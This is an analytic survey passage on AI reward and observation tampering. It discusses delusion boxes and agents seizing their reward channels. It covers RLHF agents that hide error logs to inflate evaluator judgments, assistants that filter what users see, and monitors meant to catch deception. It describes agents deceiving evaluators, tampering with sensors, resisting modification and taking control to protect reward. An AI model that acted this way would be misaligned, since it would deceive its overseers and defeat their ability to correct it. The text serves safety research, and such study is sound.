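The prediction-seeking agent would find the world hard to predict but could easily predict a delusion box that it had programmed to output zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that it will discover this early. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining programs by weight, so the agent makes roughly $\log_2(1/\rho)$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight $\rho$. Many programs contain a delusion box, so together they have more weight than the single program that describes the agent's actual world. If the weights were $2^{-20}$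 and $2^{-1000}$, for instance, the agent would make about 20 errors before it believed in the box but about 1,000 before it learned the world, so it would stop observing the world long before it had learned it.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate programs as it can. Observations it writes itself do not help, because every program with a delusion box predicts them equally well. While the agent uses the box, the total weight of the surviving programs cannot fall below that of all the programs with a delusion box. Observing the real world can reduce this weight much further, towards that of the one true program, so the agent has a reason not to use the box.

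Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and deliberately avoid the words "theorem" and "proof". Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its true environment, though they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They also assume that the agents have explored enough to think a box probably exists. Their general conclusion is still convincing for the first three agents, because each can get its maximum utility from the box and has no other source of utility to lose.

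### Who goes blind, and who fights to survive

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward along with other information about the world, and it only needs to change the reward. A reward-seeking robot could give itself the maximum reward and still see every mess on the floor. The other two agents that use the box have to change their observations, because their utility depends on the observations themselves. The goal-seeking robot has to stop seeing the real floor in order to see a clean one every time. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's behaviour to human drug use, but they think the agents that blind themselves resemble drug users more closely, since the reward-seeking agent can still reason and take in information.

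This difference matters more if something in the world can damage the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's program inside the world, so the world can read and rewrite it. They define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reward-seeking agent in a simple case where the program can change into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero.

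As long as its program is intact, the reward-seeking agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. Once the simpleton replaces that program, the reward is 0. The agent's total reward is therefore the number of steps for which its original program keeps running. The survival agent maximises the same number, so optimal agents of both kinds would act in the same way. The reward-seeking agent acquires survival as a goal, although nobody gave it that goal, because nothing else affects its reward while the box is in use. A robot in this position would have a strong reason to stop anyone from repairing its camera, and none to clean the office.

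The equivalence holds for agents that already know their environment, in a case where only two programs are possible. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way. They are less sure about the goal-seeking agent, which needs information about the world to stay safe and cannot get it while the box replaces its observations. It might first try to make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because learning about dangers means making prediction errors.

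The survival agent can also come to avoid evidence. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough bad experiences, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

### Why a trained agent might come to value the signal

*Delusion Box* notes Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. AIXI and its variants maximise a given utility by definition, but a trained system need not contain an equation that makes it do so. Its designers reward it during training, and it could come to pursue the reward, the event that the reward was meant to track, or something else that happened to accompany both.

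Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably come to pursue its reward signal. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. This assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people want. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

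Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The distal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the display, and the proximal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera records. An agent that was sure of the distal hypothesis would try to make the world better. The agent can test the two by placing paper showing a different number between the display and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the learning algorithm uses whatever input the camera sends. This evidence rules out the distal hypothesis, so the agent will get the most reward by controlling what the camera records.

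The test gives this result because the agent is learning correctly. By Good's theorem, it should take a free test, and here that test leads it away from the event. Cohen's argument needs four assumptions to reach this point and two more to reach a catastrophe:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
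3. It does not start out thinking the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent has some course of action open to it that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Some invented numbers show how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the agent gets 0.6 per step from honest work, gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.01, and could get 1 per step by tampering if that hypothesis is true. A test takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward. If the agent cares about the next $n$ steps, testing gives up 0.6 in reward for an expected gain of $0.01\times 0.4\times(n-1)$. Testing is worthwhile only if $n$ is greater than 151, so an agent that cares about only the next five steps would not test.

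The prior probability matters just as much. Under AIXI's prior, each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. If the proximal hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the distal one, its probability is about one in a million, and the test is worthwhile only for an agent with a horizon of at least roughly 1.6 million steps. The third assumption fails in Cohen's chess example, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a program that scores the game. But an agent that does useful work in the world must already model computers and cameras, so it can describe the proximal hypothesis with few extra bits.

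One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to send this message through some signal, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button", which is a little more complex but still fits the data. He thought many such steps might eventually make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and that somebody should investigate whether this is practical. By the arithmetic above, a step that added two bits would quadruple the necessary horizon.

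The last two assumptions concern what happens when people object. If the robot merely covers its camera, people will switch it off, so this won't bring reward for long. An agent that plans far enough ahead would want to protect its reward for as long as it can from people and every other threat, however unlikely. Cohen thinks this would lead it to take all the resources it could. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. An agent without the means to take control might behave well, because visible tampering would get it shut down.

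In Hear This Idea, Cohen describes designs meant to make one of the assumptions false. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little time to profit from an experiment or from seizing power. But its designers would have to account for attacks on the clock. If the agent is supposed to care about one hour of rewards but could break the timer in an hour and a half, the relevant period may be longer than an hour. A second design seals the agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and the agent cares only about the rewards it gets before that person leaves. It could still manipulate the person, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room after the door opened. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and so avoids plans unlike anything it has tried.

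### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that training on reward tends to produce an agent that pursues reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His objection begins with what reward does inside the learning algorithm. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms he has in mind, the update to the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network is

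$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A\mid S),$$

where $\pi_\theta(A\mid S)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $A$ in state $S$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward $R$ appears only as a multiplier. A large reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, but the formula does not require the network to contain any representation of reward, or to choose actions because they lead to it.

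Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Its network is processing information about trash, cans and motor commands at the time, so the reward strengthens the computations that recognise trash and pick it up. Later the AI learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons and it would then put away less trash, so an AI that already cares about putting away trash would leave the button alone. Turner recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it understands this, because an AI that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again.

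Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. He notes that evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who care about many other things.

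Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores enough to find it. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but denies that AIXI is the limit of what training produces in practice. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

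That restriction matters because an agent that predicts the reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction is targeting reward, at least as it predicts it. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that this is true of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Ring and Orseau's agents plan this way too. Turner's essay therefore does not refute their results, but it casts doubt on applying them to a network trained by a method like REINFORCE.

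Cohen's reply applies more broadly, to any agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. Cohen also finds it implausible that a system could get reward far more effectively than any person without trying to. Turner would say that an agent just wants to win at chess. Cohen would describe the same agent as certain that reward comes only from winning, and he thinks this description makes it clearer how strong a learning bias the agent would need.

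He answers the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. It selects traits only through the number of descendants people actually have, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in simulated situations before they occurred.

Turner's trash example also depends on reward matching task success throughout training. Suppose inspectors approve every clean office but also 5 per cent of offices where the mess is under a rug. An agent that aims for the inspectors' approval can then earn slightly more reward than one that aims for a clean office, and training on reward will favour it by that margin. The margin may not determine which agent training produces, because training also favours policies that are easier for the network to learn. But Turner's argument about red objects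 requires reward to match the object exactly, and human raters rarely give reward that accurately.

Even an agent with no interest in reward might want control of the button. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to prevent updates to its values that it did not endorse. The trash-collecting AI leaves the button unpressed to protect its interest in trash, and it has the same reason to stop anyone else from using the button to change its goals, whether those goals are good or mistaken.

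### Reward, or anything that looks like success

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues restated the concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), arguing that a sufficiently capable agent trained to maximise reward could do best by taking control of the process that produces the reward and then preventing people from taking it back. Turner responded in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that Bengio is wrong to claim that reinforcement learning leads to reward maximisers by definition. This criticism does not apply to Cohen's version, which relies on assumptions that he states separately and that may be false.

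Turner has nevertheless moved closer to the opposing view. He had argued that an agent would form its main goals before it knew anything about reward, much as children value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. He no longer endorses this argument for language models, because they read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that training could strengthen their thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He thinks experiments so far support him, because current models find unintended ways to appear successful but almost never change the reward itself.

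Several people who replied to the post doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One thought that recent models do not pursue literal reward but do want to "solve the task", in a sense that includes tampering with the tests. Another found literal reward-seeking plausible too, reasoning that many people would stimulate their own brains if they could do it reliably. A third replied that designers of a true reward optimiser would need to worry more about securing the reward function and less about what goal the agent had learned.

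The state of the floor affects the robot's camera image, which affects its count of messes, which affects the number that updates its network. Turner's essay is about that number. But a robot that had learned to pursue clean-looking images would hide the mess under the rug even if it did not care about the number, and the designers would be no better off. To get a clean office, they need an agent that has learned to pursue a clean floor. Turner gives good reasons to doubt that training always makes agents pursue the number, but these do not show that it makes them pursue a clean floor.

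### Designs with no stake in the answer

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents that the delusion box does not corrupt. Such an agent has no preference between good and bad news. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent's satisfaction is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to an event. This is highest when the agent is certain either way. At a prior of 0.5, it expects 0.5 without a test, 0.80 from the lenient test in the previous section, 0.82 from the 90 per cent test and 1 from a perfect one. It therefore prefers the most informative test, and a "no" can satisfy it as much as a "yes".

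However, this score is not safe if the agent can affect the event. A robot could wreck the office and so become certain that it is not clean. Ring and Orseau's agent has less reason to do this, because its goal is to rule out programs that might describe the whole environment, and it learns little from making one fact easy to predict.

Their design has other drawbacks. The agent has no reason to clean anything unless cleaning is informative. It is interested in every part of its environment, and nothing in its utility function would stop it from running harmful experiments on people. Survival alone would not satisfy it, but it must stay intact to learn, and Ring and Orseau expect the danger of modification to make it somewhat timid. Because they model each environment as a deterministic program, a stream of coin flips would appear to the agent as an endless supply of new facts. Each flip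 would rule out the programs that predicted the other result, so the agent could spend its time watching noise.

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would not pursue knowledge by acting, because it would not be an agent at all. One part of it is a world model that produces theories to explain the data. The other is an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Both take account of uncertainty, so that the system does not become too confident in one theory. In simplified form, its probability for an answer $y$ to a question $x$, given data $D$, is an average over theories $T$:

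$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T).$$

If somebody asks the system whether the office is clean and gives it a black image, it should return roughly its prior credence. The formula gives no bonus for "yes". The system also does not decide whether to turn the camera on or which inspection to arrange, so it has no opportunity to avoid a test or fake one.

This holds only if training does not reward the system for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can help make the bank fail. If training scored such forecasts by what happened after people read them, it could favour answers that made themselves true, and the system would then have a way to act on the world.

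The main practical drawback of a system that only answers questions is that somebody else has to do the cleaning. A company could turn it back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to lead to full reward and carrying out the answer. The sum over theories is also far too large to compute exactly for any realistic set of theories, so a working version would need approximations, which could be wrong in ways that its stated uncertainty did not reflect. The system's indifference to the answer also does not protect it from other people's fakes. If none of its theories included a rug over the mess, it would give the same mistaken 0.95 as any other evaluator that did not know about the rug.

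Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help researchers and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk is too high. That other AI does have a stake in the result, and it would gain by supplying evidence that brought the estimate just below the limit. The guardrail would therefore also need evidence that the other AI could not choose or fake.

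## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Companies train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person picks the better of two attempts at a task, and a training program uses many such choices to estimate how much each attempt is worth. The usual method assumes that she saw everything the agent did, but she may have seen only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an agent learns to do in that case.

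Let $\vec s$ be everything that happened in an attempt, and $G(\vec s)$ its true return, which is the total reward it would deserve by her own values if she knew all of it. She sees only the observations $O(\vec s)$. From these she forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and she judges the attempt by its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\big(\vec s'\mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s').$$

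Lang and colleagues assume that the more two attempts differ in expected return, the more reliably the evaluator picks the one with the higher expected return. The training program treats her choices as if she had seen $\vec s$ itself, so with enough comparisons it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. An agent trained on the result maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is the apparent value of its behaviour. The true value, $J$, is the average of $G$.

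If she knew the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) exactly and reasoned perfectly, the two values would be equal, even if she saw nothing. The same was true of the evaluator who knew how often an agent forced a "yes". Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic and assume that she judges each log without knowing the policy.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. If $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ are the averages of these errors under a policy, then

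$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^+-\bar E^-.$$

Suppose training produces a policy with the highest apparent value but not the highest true value. Compared with a policy that has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. The person must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in both $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ deceptive inflation, and a decrease in both $\bar E^-$ and $J$ overjustification. They prove that the trained policy must show at least one of the two if each history always produces the same observations.

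Overjustification can look like good communication. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead goes through the work in detail for the whole hour. The adviser learns more about the work, but the two of them have no time left to plan.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics card driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1. CUDA adds 10 if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also discard any error message, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, so the evaluator has to guess which happened.

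The table shows two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, she assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten, and she assigns a probability of 0.9.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
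|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but training selects the policy that hides them. A visible failure has a return of −4 and a hidden failure has a true return of −5. But the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from a run where the agent stopped, which has a return of 1, so she averages the two and judges the log at −2. She will rate a hidden failure above a visible one unless she thinks the probability that such a log hides a failure is at least five-sixths. If she knew that the agent always hid its errors, she would judge every such log at −5, and the apparent value of the policy that hides errors would fall to 3.

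A more suspicious evaluator does not help in the second case. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but she would then suspect a hidden failure. The agent gets a better judgment by trying another installation that will probably fail and letting her see any error. This overjustification reduces the true value from 1 to −2.5.

In another example, the agent gains by avoiding a test. It has installed the programming language Python and can either stop or try to add NumPy, a Python library. The installer logs an error message if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. Compared with stopping, success is worth 5 more and failure 1 less, so at even odds trying is worth 2 more on average. But if the person thinks a log without errors means success with probability 0.9, stopping appears to be worth 4.5 and trying only 1.75, because trying might produce an error message. The agent therefore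 stops and gets credit for an installation it never attempted.

If the evaluator gives success a probability of only 0.1, the agent installs NumPy with a long log that she would rather not read. The log lowers the value of a success by 1 but proves that the installation worked. This is the clearest example of accepting a loss to make good work visible. Stopping in the other case makes nothing visible, but it also meets the formal definition of overjustification because it lowers the true value and removes the small risk that she will underrate a silent success.

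### What a model of her beliefs can repair

A training program that was given the person's beliefs could treat each of her judgments as a judgment of what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices would then determine the true return function up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that would leave her expected return the same for every possible observation.

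The program can recover the true returns in the NumPy example because it has no ambiguity. The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. From her choices, the program can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, the true returns of 11 for both fit her choices no better than returns of 21 for success with errors discarded and 1 for success without discarding them. An agent trained on the returns of 21 and 1 would discard errors.

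Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in four cases, the two in the table and the two with NumPy. Knowing her beliefs led to the best policy in all but the first CUDA case, where the agent still hid its errors. The theory predicted ambiguity in the second CUDA case too, and they attribute the agent's correct choice there to luck. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

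Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But somebody still has to specify those beliefs, and people do not assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the person thinks each is present. The paper mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could use this approval as evidence that grasping is good.

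The ambiguity vanishes if weighted sums of the beliefs she forms can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. If no video ever made her think that the robot had damaged the ball, for example, her feedback could not show how much she minds damage. Lang and Forré also prove that the designers can replace her exact beliefs with any model flexible enough to represent all the returns and judgments that her true beliefs allow, as long as the model leaves no ambiguity of its own. A model with more features is more likely to include hers, but it needs more varied observations to settle the value of each. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they present the idea as preliminary and do not test it.

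Knowing what the evaluator believes about an attempt also doesn't correct her mistakes about its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) calls this problem human misprediction and distinguishes it from the one that Lang and colleagues study. A user might see a whole answer and approve of it, then act on it and do badly.

### An assistant that shares the person's goal

The agents in these examples hide things to be judged more favorably. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that wanted exactly what a person wants would ever restrict what she sees. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only she knows her preferences, so the assistant has to learn them. In the games studied in this paper, the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world.

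They call one signal less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by dropping details or adding noise, without knowing the state of the world. An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative signal. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even though interference makes her less certain.

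An assistant that shares the person's goal often has a reason to reveal errors. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, and she gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't know, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

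They find three reasons for interference. One is that the assistant has information it cannot tell her. Suppose a list shows four available versions of CUDA, only one of which is compatible with her other software. She can't identify the compatible version, but the assistant can, and it can influence her choice only by removing versions from the list. With the full list, she picks the right one a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, she always picks it, even if she doesn't know that the assistant removed anything.

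This reason disappears if the assistant can send her messages without limit or penalty. It also depends on looking at each action separately. If she knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shorter list that she could not learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore define a second kind of interference by comparing whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. Given a more informative signal, she could always ignore the extra detail and act as before. This result extends the principle behind Good's theorem, that free information cannot hurt somebody who uses it well, to two cooperating parties.

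The assistant may also interfere to learn what she wants. In the paper's example, she chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made its ordinary processor. If both computers are of the ordinary kind, her choice reveals only the weaker preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine and learn the stronger preference from her choice. The false label lowers her utility from this job by at most 1, while the right kind of machine adds 10 on a later job that the assistant will schedule for her. If the assistant would otherwise have a 50% chance of guessing the right kind, learning her preference raises her expected utility from the later job by 5.

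The assistant would not need the false label if she used her choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "graphics" whatever she thought of it, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. Letting the assistant send her messages does not remove its reason to use the false label, because she has the information it lacks. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions is enough to remove that reason, but they note that in practice an assistant with many decisions to make could annoy her by asking about each one.

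The remaining reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues model human error by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is its expected value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta=1$, she gets 3.86 on average from the manual and 3.93 from the summary. When she reads in the manual that the difference is only 1, she chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4, so she chooses wrongly only 2 per cent of the time.

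More communication would not help, since neither of them has private information. A person who never made mistakes would get 4 with either the manual or the summary, and one who chose almost at random would do slightly better with the manual. The summary's advantage is small and depends on assuming that people choose less accurately when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues did not test this on people.

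They also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with two qualities. She sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them and can hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the average payoff, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products. When her choices were almost random, it did best to hide four of the five, in effect making the choice for her, even though it had information about only two. An assistant that underestimated her competence would have the same incentive, so even one that shares her goal may leave her little to decide.

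The theorems about when interference is unnecessary apply to every game of this type. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that its model is one of these games. In that model, an assistant can act, defer to a person who may switch it off, or switch itself off.

### What a ban on hiding would cost

An assistant that removes versions from a list may therefore be trying to help, so hiding an observation does not by itself show that an agent has a bad goal. A ban on hiding observations would stop the agent in the CUDA example from discarding its errors, but it would also reduce the chance of picking a compatible version from certainty to one in four.

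Much of this harm arises because the assistant can't explain itself. If it could show the full list and mark the incompatible versions, the ban would do almost no harm. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let them override it. Telling users would also help separate the good cases from the bad ones, because the filtered list works just as well if the person knows about the filter, while hiding errors benefits the agent only as long as she underestimates how often it does so.

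The false label on the computer is harder to classify. The assistant shares her goal, but she would reveal nothing about graphics machines if she knew that both computers were ordinary. A disclosure rule would forbid the label and make the assistant ask her instead. Asking is probably worth the extra time, because someone who discovers one false label has reason to doubt all the others.

Disclosure also has to be checked. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of what the agent did and write a critique of any deception it finds. A fixed verifier then compares the critique with the record. The verifier rewards the monitor for a correct accusation, penalises it for a false or missed one, and reduces the agent's reward when it confirms deception. Li and colleagues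 object that modelling the evaluator's beliefs, as Lang and colleagues propose, requires somebody to write those beliefs down, which does not work for open-ended tasks.

They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent will not deceive and the monitor will report correctly if the expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from evaluation errors. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors has an apparent value of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for showing them. Half the attempts fail, so a penalty of more than 2 for each hidden failure would remove the advantage. The theorem requires more than 3 because its condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The result also holds if the verifier makes some mistakes. If a correct accusation scores $c$ and a false one $-c$, the verifier's average error must stay below $c/2$, so that it never ranks a wrong critique above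 a right one, and the penalty must still be large enough.

Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They report that the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative. It also raised success without deception by 15.3 per cent on a search task and 39.8 per cent on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. These results are encouraging for agents whose actions leave a complete record, but they do not show what happens when an agent can alter the record itself.

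The proof also assumes that at least one of the truly best policies involves no deception. If a verifier counted every filtered list as deception, and the assistant had no other way to share what it knew, this assumption would be false. The penalty would then push the assistant towards showing the full list, and the person would have to guess again.

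## Goals defined over the world instead of the signal

A monitor that reads the full record of an agent's work can catch the agent hiding errors, but only while the agent cannot alter the record. Designers could instead try to remove the agent's reason for altering it. An agent with a state-based utility, which depends on the state of the world rather than on evidence about it, has no such reason. If its goal is a clean floor, for example, falsifying the record does not make the floor cleaner. Nobody can observe the state of the world directly, so to build such an agent, designers need a stand-in for that state and have to make the agent's goal refer to the right part of the stand-in.

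### Two paths from an action to a reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables can affect which others. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through the variable, to its reward. Designers can therefore look for such paths to find the variables the agent might gain by influencing. Even where there is a path, the agent may gain nothing, since an arrow shows only a possible effect.

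Their model of observation tampering includes a variable $\Theta^O$, which describes how the state of the world produces an observation:

$$O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t).$$

For the cleaning robot, $S_t$ includes the dirt on the floor, and $\Theta^O_t$ includes whether something covers the lens. The robot's action can reach its reward along two paths:

$$A_1\to S_2\to O_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

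The robot uses the path through $S_2$ when it cleans the floor, and the path through $\Theta^O_2$ when it covers the lens with a picture of a clean floor. Both paths pass through $O_2$, so an evaluator that sees only the latest image cannot tell which path the robot took.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent can push objects, and its task is to bring the diamond to the goal area. It sees only four cells, above and to the right of its position, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One special cell adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The agent gets the most reward by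 filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, whether or not it moves the real diamond.

In this grid, the agent and the evaluator share a camera, so an agent that covers the lens with fakes can no longer see the real objects. This gives it some reason to keep the lens clear, because what it sees now helps it choose actions that bring reward later. But the reason is weak, since an agent that remembers the way to the goal area can walk there blind and then keep collecting reward without seeing anything.

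Separate sensors remove even this weak reason not to tamper. If a ceiling camera supplies the evaluator's images and the robot steers by its own camera, the robot can hang a picture in front of the ceiling camera and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the sensors are separate. A separate camera can still be safer if it is placed where the robot cannot reach it.

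### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has done and seen, instead of from the latest image. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function can use the agent's history to give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, the function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. An agent that visits the fake-diamond cell has departed from the policy and gets nothing.

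This function has little practical use, because designers who could write it would already know how to do the task and could program the agent directly. They want a function that recognises a finished task however the agent finished it. Such a function would have to interpret each image in light of everything the agent had done before. A rule against covering the lens would not catch a robot that dimmed the lights or moved a cupboard in front of the dirt. The designers would have to foresee each trick, and a more capable agent would probably find some they had missed.

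Once an agent has replaced its reward function with another, the original function can no longer penalise the agent. To address this, Everitt and colleagues would combine history-based reward with a design like Dewey's, in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Everitt and colleagues adapt the other remedy from Hibbard's state-based utility functions. The agent uses each observation to update its belief state, and the reward function scores that belief state. A robot that knowingly tapes a picture over its lens therefore gains no reward, because the picture does not change its beliefs.

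Hibbard's agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states $z$ that the model says could have produced that history, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The agent has to discover that there are hidden states. In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, which together run through a cycle of seven patterns. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the opposite of its expected value. The agent sees two of the variables and can overwrite what it sees with made-up values. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't keep track of a cycle of seven. When the agent stops overwriting, the cycle usually reappears at the point it would have reached anyway. The simplest model that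 explains all this has three variables outside the agent, which keep changing while the agent sees the values it made up.

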